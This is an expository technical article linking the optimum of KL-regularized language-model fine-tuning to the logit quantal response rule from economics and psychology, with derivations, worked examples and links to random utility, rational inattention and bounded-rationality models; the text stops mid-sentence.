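# KL-regularized policies as noisy rational choosers: the link to quantal response theory

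## Two models of imperfect choice

Quantal response theory, from psychology and economics, describes people who usually, but not always, choose the better option. KL-regularized reinforcement learning trains AI systems, mostly language models, by rewarding good output and penalizing drift from a reference model. Researchers developed the two for different purposes, but their central formulas are nearly identical. Economists have studied such noisy choosers for decades, and some of what they have learned might help people who train and interpret models.

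### The noisy chooser

Textbook economics treats a person facing several options as a maximizer, who works out the expected payoff of each option and takes the one with the largest. Game theorists call this a best response. It implies that behaviour changes abruptly. If option 1 pays a cent more than option 2, the person always takes option 1, and if option 2 then gains two cents, the person always takes option 2. Experimental subjects do respond to payoffs, but their choices vary more than this all-or-nothing prediction allows.

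A quantal response turns the switch into a slope. The term covers any rule under which a person chooses better options more often than worse ones without always choosing the best. The most common version is the logit rule. For two options with payoffs $u_1$ and $u_2$, it gives the probability of choosing the first as

$$P(1)=\frac{e^{\lambda u_1}}{e^{\lambda u_1}+e^{\lambda u_2}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(u_1-u_2)}}.$$

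Each additional option adds a term to the denominator. The parameter λ, called the precision, sets how strongly choice responds to payoff differences. In *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) plot the rule against the payoff difference for λ = 0.2 and λ = 2. Both curves are S-shaped and pass through one half where the two payoffs are equal. On the flatter curve (λ = 0.2), a payoff advantage of 1 raises the chance of choosing the better option to only 55%, and an advantage of 5 raises it to 73%. On the steeper curve (λ = 2), the same advantages raise it to 88% and more than 99.99%.

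At λ = 0, payoffs have no influence, so the person picks each option equally often. As λ grows without limit, the curve approaches a step, which is the best response again. In between, the person makes mistakes, but less often when they would lose more payoff.

Only the product of λ and the payoff difference enters the formula. An advantage of 10 at λ = 0.2 therefore produces the same 88% probability as an advantage of 1 at λ = 2. The precision λ has meaning only relative to the units of payoff, so an experimenter who records earnings in cents instead of dollars must divide λ by 100 to describe the same behaviour.

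The logit rule uses exponentials so that choice probabilities depend only on the difference between payoffs. This avoids two problems with an older, simpler rule, which makes the probability of an option its share of the total payoff, $u_1/(u_1+u_2)$. As Goeree and colleagues point out, that rule breaks down when payoffs are negative, and its predictions change when every payoff rises by the same amount. With payoffs of 1 and 2, it gives the worse option a one-in-three chance. Adding 100 to both raises that chance to nearly one half, although the difference between the payoffs is still 1.

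The idea that choice is noisy came from the psychology of perception. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), observed that a person comparing the same two weights or handwriting samples gives different answers on different occasions, and he modelled each item's perceived value as varying according to a bell curve. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the ratio rule differently, from a condition on how choice probabilities must fit together across different sets of options, which *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* calls the "celebrated Luce Choice Axiom". The economist Daniel McFadden used both men's work to forecast travel demand. Psychologists had treated choice itself as random, but McFadden, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), treated each person's choice as deterministic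 and attributed the randomness to factors the analyst cannot observe. Before San Francisco's BART railway opened, his team predicted that it would carry 6.3% of work trips, while the official forecast was about 15%. The actual share in 1975 was 6.2%, though McFadden later admitted in Access Magazine that the team had been right partly for the wrong reasons, because it had overestimated how far people would walk to a station. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, then applied these statistical models to games, where each player's payoffs depend on the other players' noisy choices.

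### The trained model

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. The product of these probabilities over an answer's tokens is the probability of the whole answer, so the model defines a probability for every complete answer to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, a rule that assigns a probability to each available action or answer is called a policy. Here π(y) denotes the probability of answer y, with the prompt left implicit. The reward r(y) is a number that scores the answer, and training adjusts the policy to raise the average reward.

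Nobody can write down a formula for a good summary or a helpful reply, so developers usually learn the reward from people's choices. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed people pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post and asked which was better. From a dataset of about 65,000 such comparisons they trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the answers. The prediction takes this form:

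$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which is the two-option logit rule with reward in place of payoff and the precision set to 1. Training searches for the rewards that make the recorded human choices as probable as possible. If one summary's reward is 1 higher than another's, the model predicts that people will prefer it 73% of the time. Only differences in reward affect these predictions, so the data cannot fix the zero point, and Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that human-written reference summaries averaged zero. Koyejo notes in *Human Preference Models*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, that what choice modellers call utility is called reward in reinforcement learning.

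So a model of noisy human choice is already in use before anyone trains the policy. That model describes the labelers, but the relevant comparison with quantal response theory involves the trained policy.

A policy that only maximized the reward would put all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, which is often terrible. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment that rewarded a version of the language model GPT-2 for continuing stories in a positive tone, as judged by a classifier trained on product reviews. Without any restraint, the model produced strings like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier had learned to tell happy reviews from unhappy ones, but nothing in its training taught it to give low scores to text that no reviewer would write.

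The restraint that Ziegler and colleagues normally used was a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, written π_ref, which was the language model as it stood before reward training. They measured the distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{ref})=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y)}.$$

The KL divergence of the policy from the reference is the average logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the reference's, taken over answers sampled from the policy. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

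Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B. The reference gives each with probability one half, and after training the policy gives A 90% of the time. Answer A is now 1.8 times as probable as before, and ln 1.8 is 0.588. Answer B is a fifth as probable as before, and ln 0.2 is −1.609. The KL divergence of the policy from the reference is 0.9 × 0.588 − 0.1 × 1.609, or about 0.37 nats. It would be zero if the policy had not changed, and it can never be negative. Swapping the two distributions gives a different number, 0.51, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

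Promoting an answer that is unlikely under the reference also produces a far larger divergence. If the reference gave A only a 1% chance, raising it to just one half would produce a divergence of 1.61 nats. If the reference gave A no chance, the divergence would be infinite and no finite reward could offset it.

Put reward and penalty together and the result is the KL-regularized objective. Training looks for the policy that maximizes

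$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{ref}),$$

the expected reward minus β times the divergence. The KL coefficient β works as a price, the amount of reward the policy must gain to justify one more nat of divergence. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward model so that its scores had a standard deviation of 1 on the original model's output. When they set β to 0.1 for summarizing news articles, a nat cost a tenth of a standard deviation of reward; for Reddit posts they used 0.03.

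In other experiments they set a target divergence and adjusted β automatically during training, because runs with the same β had sometimes ended at quite different divergences. For positive-sounding continuations, the target was 10 nats. At that divergence, a typical continuation is about 22,000 times as probable under the new policy as under the old one, which works out to a factor of about 1.5 per token over 24 tokens.

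The penalty predates its use with large language models. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, trained a network on melodies and then rewarded it for obeying rules of music theory. Because they knew the rules didn't fully describe good music, they penalized divergence from the original network to preserve what it had learned from real melodies and to keep its output varied. Ziegler and colleagues similarly used the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a few outputs and to keep it close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores can be trusted. In their style tasks, the researchers asked people to judge only the style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

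The KL penalty does not correct a wrong reward. When Ziegler and colleagues were training a model at OpenAI, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward but left in place the penalty that kept the model's output close to natural language. The model learned to write fluent text of exactly the kind that the labelers had been told to rate lowest.

### Where the formulas meet

In the earlier example with two answers, A has a reward of 1, B has a reward of 0, the reference picks each half the time, and β = 0.5. A policy that stays at the reference scores 0.5. A policy that always answers A gets the full reward of 1, but it diverges from the reference by 0.69 nats, so the penalty of 0.5 × 0.69 reduces its score to 0.65. The best policy answers A 88% of the time and scores about 0.72.

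The logit rule gave the same 88% for a person with precision 2 who faces a payoff advantage of 1, and 2 is 1/β. When the reference is uniform, the policy that maximizes the objective is exactly the logit rule with λ = 1/β. *EvoQRE* (2026), which models drivers in traffic simulations, states this equivalence as a formal proposition for training with an entropy bonus, the special case in which the reference is uniform.

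The two formulas are not quite the same because language models do not have uniform references. Suppose the reference had given A a 10% chance instead of 50%. With the same rewards and the same β, the best policy would answer A 45% of the time, so it would give the worse answer more often than the better one. A logit chooser with positive precision and these payoffs would always favor the better answer. In general, the optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{ref}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, which is the logit rule multiplied by the reference probability.

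Some models of human decision-making already contain such a factor. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) describes a boundedly rational chooser who starts from a prior policy and tilts it toward better actions, using the same mathematics as the trained model. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), physicists know the formula as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, control theorists were using it by the mid-2000s, and researchers who fine-tune language models "largely rediscovered" it.

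It is unclear how much else carries over with the formula. Economists know how to estimate λ from choices, they know some situations in which the logit rule fails badly, and they have a theory of how several noisy choosers interact. All of this would be useful to anyone who has to pick β or understand a trained model's behaviour. But the formula may not mean the same thing in both settings. An economist infers λ from what people did, whereas a developer chooses β before training begins. When a person takes the worse option 12% of the time, the usual explanation is error or a preference that the observer missed. When the optimal policy does so, it is because that rate maximizes its objective. Actual training may not reach that optimum. Ziegler and colleagues found a significant gap after two million training samples, although longer training largely closed it.

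Symbols change from paper to paper, which makes the comparison harder to follow. Here β is always the penalty coefficient, also called the temperature, and λ = 1/β is the precision. Jaques and colleagues write the coefficient as c, *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses η, and *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) uses τ. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* writes it as 1/κ, so κ is a precision. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) uses ε for precision, though most readers will associate that letter with small errors.

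*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) is the easiest to misread, because it writes the coefficient as 1/β, so its β is the inverse of the β used here. There, β = 0.1 means a penalty of 10 per nat, a hundred times as strong as the penalty Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, which they also wrote as β = 0.1.

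## Why the KL-regularized optimum is a logit rule with a prior

Basic calculus is enough to derive the optimal policy, which is the logit rule multiplied by the reference probability. The proof also gives a meaning to the factor that makes the probabilities add up to one and shows where the reference policy enters the logit rule.

### Deriving the optimum

For a single prompt, the problem is to choose a probability π(y) for every possible answer. Yu, Xing and Xue (2026), in *EXACT*, a paper on adapting a model's answers to individual users, solve it with a Lagrange multiplier, the standard device for maximizing something under a constraint. The constraint here is that the probabilities sum to one. With μ as the multiplier, the function to maximize is

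$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y)}+\mu\Big(\sum_y \pi(y)-1\Big).$$

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(y) is zero:

$$r(y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y)}-\beta+\mu=0.$$

Since β and μ are the same for every answer, $r(y)-\beta\ln[\pi(y)/\pi_{ref}(y)]$ must be too. This quantity is the answer's net reward, meaning its reward minus its penalty. If one answer had a higher net reward than another, shifting a little probability to it from the other would increase the objective, so the policy would not be optimal.

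Solving for π(y) gives $\pi_{ref}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ times a constant, and the constraint fixes the constant:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{ref}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{ref}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Probabilities also cannot be negative, but the optimum satisfies this constraint automatically. As π(y) approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so the derivative of the objective with respect to π(y) grows without limit. The optimum therefore gives some probability to every answer the reference allows, however low its reward.

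The solution is unique because the objective is strictly concave: it has a single peak. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) reaches the same conclusion without a multiplier, by rewriting the objective as

$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only maximizer. Any other policy has an objective value lower by exactly β times its divergence from π*.

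The best achievable score for a prompt is therefore β ln Z, where the normalizing constant Z is the average of $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ over answers drawn from the reference. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) state this result alongside the formula for the policy in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*.

Computing Z directly is infeasible for a language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{113}$ answers of 24 tokens. But Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it drops out of comparisons between two answers. Yu and colleagues describe how Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common training method, uses this. DPO solves the formula for the reward, which gives $r(y)=\beta\ln[\pi^*(y)/\pi_{ref}(y)]+\beta\ln Z$, and substitutes the result into the Bradley-Terry model. The Z terms cancel, so developers can train the policy on human comparisons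 without first training a reward model.

The proof assumes that the policy can be any distribution over answers. A neural network can produce only the distributions its weights allow, and theorists often assume that the optimum is among them, as Xie, Foster and colleagues do in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024).

### Matching the terms

| Logit rule | KL-regularized optimum |
|---|---|
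| Option | Answer y |
| Payoff | Reward r(y) |
| Precision λ | 1/β |
| Sum of exponentials in the denominator | Z, the same sum weighted by the reference |
| Nothing: all options start equal | Reference probability π_ref(y) |

If the reference is uniform over N answers, the factor 1/N appears in the numerator and in every term of Z. It cancels, and the plain logit rule remains. For any other reference, the prior can move into the exponent, because $\pi_{ref}(y)=e^{\ln \pi_{ref}(y)}$:

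$$\pi^*(y)\propto \exp\left(\frac{r(y)+\beta\ln\pi_{ref}(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

This is again a plain logit rule, with β ln π_ref(y) added to the payoff. The added term is never positive, and it is lowest for the answers that are least likely under the reference policy.

*Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2017) makes the same substitution in a model of a person who must spend effort to learn about the options. Matějka and McKay had shown in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* that such a person follows a logit rule that also depends on prior beliefs. The prior in that rule must equal the person's own average choice probabilities over all the situations that might arise, so it is part of the solution, whereas a language model's reference policy is supplied by the developer.

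Language models already store the prior in this additive form. The network computes a score for each possible next token, called a logit, and exponentiates the scores to get probabilities. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) carries out the Lagrange derivation for a single token and expresses the optimum as the old logit plus the token's advantage divided by β. (The advantage is how much better the token is than the model's average choice at that point.)

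Discrete choice models contain extra payoffs similar to β ln π_ref(y). A model of commuting might include the fare and travel time of each way to work, plus an alternative-specific constant for the bus, which stands for everything else that makes people like or avoid buses. β ln π_ref(y) is equivalent to such a constant as long as β is fixed, but not when β changes, because its value changes with β.

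### An example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers with rewards 0, 1 and 2, and the reference prefers them in the opposite order.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Reference | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| Plain logit rule at temperature 1 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

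At β = 1, the weights $\pi_{ref}(y)\,e^{r(y)}$ are 0.6 × 1 = 0.600, 0.3 × 2.718 = 0.815 and 0.1 × 7.389 = 0.739. They sum to Z = 2.154, and dividing by Z gives the probabilities in the table. The average reward is 1.06 and the divergence from the reference is 0.30 nats, so the score is 0.77, which equals ln Z, as expected. Staying at the reference would score 0.50. Always giving answer 3 would score −0.30, because making a 10% answer certain produces a divergence of 2.30 nats.

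The net rewards are also equal, at 0.77 each. Answer 1 is less likely than under the reference, so the penalty adds 0.77 to its reward of 0. The penalty subtracts 0.23 from answer 2's reward of 1 and 1.23 from answer 3's reward of 2.

Halving β to 0.5 squares the exponential factors. The weights become 0.600, 2.217 and 5.460, so answer 3 now has about two thirds of the probability. A plain logit chooser at temperature 1 has almost the same choice probabilities, so it may be impossible to tell from choices alone whether a chooser has a strong prior and a low temperature or no prior and a higher temperature.

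The analogy with alternative-specific constants fails when β changes, because the extra payoff β ln π_ref(y) is proportional to β. In the same example, the extra payoffs at β = 1 are −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30. An analyst who treated them as fixed constants and then halved β would predict probabilities of 0.23, 0.42 and 0.35, which are far from the true optimum.

As λ goes to zero and reward stops mattering, a plain logit chooser approaches picking each option equally often, even if fixed constants are added to the rewards, while the KL-regularized policy returns to the reference. At β = 100, the three probabilities match the reference values of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 to two decimals.

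As in the earlier example with two answers, the reference can make a worse answer more likely than a better one. Here answer 2, the worse answer, is more likely than answer 3 at β = 1. In general, the worse answer is more likely whenever β times the logarithm of the ratio of its reference probability to the better answer's exceeds the difference in reward. The reference makes answer 2 three times as likely as answer 3, and ln 3 is 1.10, so answer 3 becomes the more likely of the two only once β falls below 0.91. If two answers have the same reward, their relative odds equal the reference odds for every β.

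An answer with zero reference probability also has zero probability under the optimal policy, because the penalty for using it is infinite. *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017) notes this for a broad family of regularized problems. Fosgerau and colleagues describe such an answer as an option whose shifted payoff is minus infinity, and call the remaining options the consideration set. A plain logit chooser, by contrast, picks each option with a finite payoff some of the time.

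A language model's exponentiated scores are never exactly zero, so enough extra reward can make even a very unlikely answer as probable as another. An answer that is a billion times less likely than another under the reference policy needs 20.7β more reward to be equally likely under the KL-regularized optimum. At β = 0.1, that is only about 2 units.

Training has to sample a good option before it can reinforce that option. Xie and colleagues prove that this can take extremely long, even with only two options, for a version of DPO that learns from comparisons between samples of its own current policy. For some reference policies that rarely choose the better option, the learned policy can remain at least 0.125 short of the best score for $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds, which is about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01. The KL-regularized optimum gives the rare option most of the probability at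 such a low β, but a learner that never samples that option gets no evidence that it is better.

### From whole answers to tokens

A language model writes its answers token by token, and whether the logit rule also describes each choice of token depends on how a token's payoff is defined.

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) treats generation as a chain of decisions. The state s is the prompt plus all tokens so far, the action a is the next token, and the next state s′ is s with that token added. The reward usually arrives only when the answer is complete, but the KL penalty splits across tokens, because an answer's probability is a product of token probabilities and the logarithm of a product is a sum.

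For a whole answer, the payoff in the logit rule is simply its reward. A token in the middle of an answer earns nothing by itself, and its value lies in what the model can write after it. Let Q(s,a) be the value of adding token a to text s, and V(s) the value of having reached s. In the notation of Xie and colleagues, the optimal policy for tokens is

$$\pi^*(a|s)=\pi_{ref}(a|s)\,e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta},$$

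with values that satisfy

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\beta\ln\sum_a \pi_{ref}(a|s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta},$$

where V is zero once the answer has ended. Rafailov and colleagues get the same policy by counting β ln π_ref(a|s) as an additional reward for each token, which is the extra payoff from before, one token at a time.

This pair of equations is the soft Bellman recursion. The ordinary Bellman equation sets the value of a position to the value of its best move. The soft version replaces that maximum with a smoother function, so V(s) is close to the largest Q among the tokens the reference allows when β is very small, and close to the average Q under the reference when β is very large.

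We can apply the recursion to the three-answer example by working backward with β = 1. Suppose answer 1 begins with the token A, and answers 2 and 3 both begin with B. The reference starts with A 60% of the time and B 40%. After B, it continues to answer 2 with probability 0.75 and answer 3 with probability 0.25, which reproduces the reference probabilities in the table. The value of having written A is 0, the reward of answer 1. The value of having written B is ln(0.75e + 0.25e²), or 1.36. The first-token weights are therefore 0.6 for A and 0.4 × e^1.36 = 1.55 for B, so the policy starts with B 72% of the time. After B, it continues to answer 2 with probability 0.52 and answer 3 with probability 0.48. Multiplying along each path gives 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, the same probabilities as before.

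The value 1.36 is higher than 1.25, the reference policy's average reward after B, because the trained policy chooses better than the reference. It is lower than 1.48, the trained policy's average reward after B, because it subtracts the 0.12 KL penalty that the trained policy is still expected to incur.

Immediate reward does not favor B as the first token, so a policy based only on immediate reward would keep the reference's 60–40 split there and apply the logit rule only to the second token. The three answers would have probabilities of 0.60, 0.21 and 0.19, and the average reward would be 0.59 instead of 1.06.

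The agreement in the example holds in general. When we multiply the optimal token probabilities along an answer, each V(s′) in one token's exponent cancels the −V(s) in the next. Only the final reward and the value of the prompt $s_0$ remain in the exponent, so the product is $\pi_{ref}(y)\,e^{(r(y)-V(s_0))/\beta}$. This is the whole-answer formula, with V(s₀) = β ln Z.

Ignoring the future also changes the result in "sharpening," which raises the probabilities of a model's answers to a power and rescales them. Squaring them gives the KL-regularized optimum for β = 1 when each answer's reward is the logarithm of its reference probability. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes two tokens, each a or b. It starts with a 60% of the time and then repeats a 90% of the time, but after b it picks either token with equal probability. Squaring the probabilities of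 whole answers and rescaling leaves 21% on answers that begin with b. Squaring and rescaling the next-token probabilities at each step leaves 31%, because the first step compares only 0.6 with 0.4 and ignores how the probability of b is split between two less likely answers. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) derives a correction factor for each token by raising the probability of each possible continuation after it to the same power and adding the results. The token-by-token method is exact only if this factor is the same for all possible next tokens.

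### The same recursion in economics

Economists used this recursion long before it was applied to language models. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, Zurcher decided whether to keep or replace each bus's engine. Keeping an old engine saves money now but risks higher costs later, so a model of these choices has to include the future. The recorded replacements came at anywhere from 82,400 to 387,300 miles, so a simple rule with a single replacement mileage could not fit them.

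Rust therefore gave each option a random payoff that Zurcher could see and the economist could not. With a suitable distribution for these payoffs, the probability of replacing an engine follows the logit rule. The exponent contains the current payoff plus the discounted expected value of the future, and that future value is again the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. If current choices had no effect on later ones, the future term would be the same for both options and cancel, leaving the one-shot logit rule.

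*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that dynamic discrete choice models like Rust's match reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus. If the random payoffs have mean zero and standard scale, and the bonus has a coefficient of 1, both models have the same values, policy, and distribution of observed behavior. Adding ln π_ref(a|s) to the payoff of each action extends the match from a uniform reference policy to any other.

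The recursive logit model from transport research resembles text generation even more closely. In this model, a traveler chooses one street at a time. *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (2019) shows that the probabilities of these choices multiply to give a single logit rule over all complete routes, so nobody has to list the routes. As with tokens, each choice determines the next state, and the model does not discount the future. AI researchers independently proposed an equivalent model.

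The state must contain everything that matters for later choices. A state built from traffic data may not, because the records can omit a driver's habits or private information, as *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) points out. This is less of a problem for a language model writing a single answer, because the state includes the whole text so far.

The step-by-step rule also matches the rule for complete paths only if each choice fully determines the next state. Zurcher could not know how many miles a bus would cover in the coming month, and a language model that queries a search engine halfway through an answer cannot predict the results with certainty. The logit rule still holds at each step, with the average of V over possible next states in place of V(s′). But the formula for whole paths fails, as Xie and colleagues note. The reward of a finished path then depends partly on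 chance outcomes that the policy could not take into account when it chose.

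## What the randomness stands for

In Rust's model of bus engine replacement, Harold Zurcher always takes the option with the higher total payoff. His choices look random only because the economist cannot see part of that payoff. Other theories give the same choice probabilities but assume that the chooser makes mistakes, deliberates only briefly or lacks information. Whether "noisy rational chooser" is a good description of a KL-regularized policy therefore depends on what the randomness represents.

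### Hidden payoffs

In a random utility model, each option y has a visible payoff r(y) plus a hidden one, and the person takes the option with the largest total. Suppose the hidden payoffs are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail, with scale β. The probability that option y's total is at most t is then

$$\exp\left(-w(y)\,e^{-t/\beta}\right),\qquad w(y)=e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

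For option y to win with a total of t, every other total must be below t. We therefore multiply the density of y's total at t by the other options' probabilities of falling below t. The exponents add up, so the product contains the sum W of all the weights w. Integrating over t gives

$$P(y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\frac{w(y)}{\beta}\,e^{-t/\beta}\exp\left(-W e^{-t/\beta}\right)dt=\frac{w(y)}{W},$$

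which is the logit rule. The temperature β measures how widely the hidden payoffs vary: their standard deviation is about 1.28β.

Adding β ln π_ref(y) to the mean of each hidden payoff multiplies w(y) by π_ref(y) and produces the KL-regularized optimum. The same kind of shift arises when an option comes in several copies, each with its own hidden payoff, because the best of n copies has a mean payoff β ln n higher than a single copy. Reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 therefore have the same effect as a menu with six copies of answer 1, three of answer 2 and one of answer 3.

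People in this model tend to choose an option when its hidden payoff is high. In the earlier three-answer example with β = 1, the hidden payoff, including the shift of ln π_ref(y), averages 1.34 when answer 1 is chosen, 0.34 when answer 2 is chosen and −0.66 when answer 3 is chosen. Before the shift, every hidden payoff averages 0.58. Subtracting that constant leaves 0.77, −0.23 and −1.23, exactly the amounts that the KL penalty added or subtracted. Fosgerau and colleagues prove a general version of this match, in which an entropy term equals the average hidden payoff of the chosen option. The same number can therefore represent either a penalty for choosing precisely or a payoff that the observer did not see.

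The weak point of the hidden-payoff explanation is its reliance on the Gumbel distribution. McFadden and the psychologist John Yellott proved that independent hidden payoffs yield the logit rule only if they follow this distribution, but Matějka and McKay see no clear economic or psychological reason why they should. Software can sample a language model's next token the same way, by adding Gumbel noise to every token's score and choosing the token with the highest total. This noise comes from a random number generator and doesn't represent any hidden reason to prefer a token.

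### Effort against slips

A person may know which option is best and still fail to carry out the choice. Mattsson and Weibull (2002), in *Probabilistic choice and procedurally bounded rationality*, assume that implementing any desired outcome takes effort. An earlier version was titled *Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes* (2000). In their model, the decision maker picks the choice probabilities that maximize expected payoff minus the disutility of effort, and one particular disutility function gives the logit rule. If the disutility is β times the KL divergence, in nats, from a default behavior, the decision maker's problem is the KL-regularized objective solved in the previous section.

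It is not obvious why effort should grow with the KL divergence. *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* (Engh, 2025) gives an argument for a similar cost, that of filtering a mixed stock of products until it has a desired composition. Suppose the cost per remaining product depends only on the factor by which filtering has multiplied that product's share. If doubling a share and then tripling it costs as much as multiplying it by six at once, the cost must be proportional to the logarithm of that factor. Its average over the filtered stock is then proportional to the KL divergence of the filtered stock from the original.

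A large menu has a different value under control costs than under hidden payoffs. With ten options that each pay 5, a person with hidden payoffs expects 5 plus the average hidden payoff, plus another 2.3β because the best of ten draws is usually high. A person with control costs and a uniform default gets exactly 5, since no effort could improve on picking at random. The KL-regularized objective gives the same result as control costs here. If all answers have the same reward, the best score equals that reward, however many answers there are.

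### Deliberation that stops early

Ortega and Braun (2013), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information-processing costs*, treat deliberation as a change from a prior policy to a new one. They measure the cost of this change by the KL divergence between the two policies, using mathematics from physics, where changing a system's state requires work. Expected utility minus this cost is the free energy, which is the same quantity as J(π).

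The decision maker doesn't need to know about this penalty. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Lee, 2018) describes an agent that tries only to maximize its expected utility and runs out of resources. To an outside observer, the agent appears to have been maximizing free energy.

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, give a procedure that produces the right probabilities without comparing all the options. It requires a prior to draw from and the highest payoff available, $r_{max}$:

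1. Draw an option y from the prior.
2. Accept it with probability $e^{(r(y)-r_{max})/\beta}$.
3. After a rejection, start again.

In the three-answer example with β = 1, the chooser always accepts answer 3, accepts answer 2 37% of the time and accepts answer 1 14% of the time. Answer 1 is drawn most often, which partly offsets its low acceptance rate, and the accepted answers have probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, the same as before. A chooser with a higher temperature is less patient and accepts an answer after fewer draws. The average number of draws is $e^{r_{max}/\beta}/Z$, which is 3.4 at β = 1 and 6.6 at β = 0.5. As β approaches zero, the average rises to ten because the chooser accepts only answer 3.

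*Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) studies Soft Best-of-N, a close relative of this procedure for language models. The reference model writes N candidate answers, and a program picks one of them with probability proportional to $e^{r(y)/\beta}$. With N = 1, this is the reference policy. As N grows, the results approach the KL-regularized optimum without any retraining.

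Ortega and Lee also show that the same policy solves a game against an imaginary adversary. After the agent commits to a policy, the adversary can reduce each option's payoff, but it incurs a penalty that grows exponentially with the reduction and is largest for options that are common under the prior. The adversary's best response leaves every option with the same net payoff. If the agent always gave answer 3, the adversary would sharply reduce that answer's payoff, so the agent spreads its choices. The randomness then hedges against payoffs that might turn out worse than they look. Developers give a similar reason for penalizing divergence, which is that they do not fully trust the reward model.

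### Paying for information

The person in Matějka and McKay's model does not know the payoffs. Each possible situation has its own payoff v(y) for every option, and the person knows how often each situation occurs but not which one has arisen. The person can investigate, at a cost of β for each nat by which uncertainty falls on average. (Matějka and McKay write this cost as λ, which here denotes 1/β.) The cost is proportional to the number of yes-or-no questions the person would expect to ask.

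Two findings that lead to the same choice are wasteful, because the person has paid to tell them apart and then ignored the difference. An optimal investigation therefore reveals only which option to take. Its cost is β times the KL divergence of the choice probabilities in each situation from the average choice probabilities $\bar p$, averaged over situations, so the person maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_v\left[\sum_y \pi(y|v)\,v(y)-\beta\,D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|v)\,\|\,\bar p\big)\right].$$

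For a given $\bar p$, each situation is a separate KL-regularized problem with solution $\pi(y|v)\propto \bar p(y)\,e^{v(y)/\beta}$. The person then chooses $\bar p$ to maximize the average of $\beta\ln\sum_y \bar p(y)\,e^{v(y)/\beta}$ over situations.

A simplified version of Matějka and McKay's travel example illustrates this last step. A train has a known payoff of 0.65. A bus has a payoff of 1 if it is fast and 0 if it is slow, with equal probability. At β = 1, checking whether the bus is fast is not worthwhile, so the traveler always takes the train. At β = 0.5, the traveler does some checking and takes the bus 33% of the time when it is fast and 6% of the time when it is slow. The average, 19%, is the bus's prior probability in the formula. Halving β, the cost of information, therefore raises that prior from zero to 19%, whereas a language model's reference policy stays the same when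 a developer changes β.

A rationally inattentive person also never takes an option that is worse than another in every situation, whereas a KL-regularized policy sometimes will if the reference policy gives that option some probability.

Engh's model contains both kinds of prior. A shopper has to learn what the products are as well as which one suits the circumstances. The choice probabilities are proportional to

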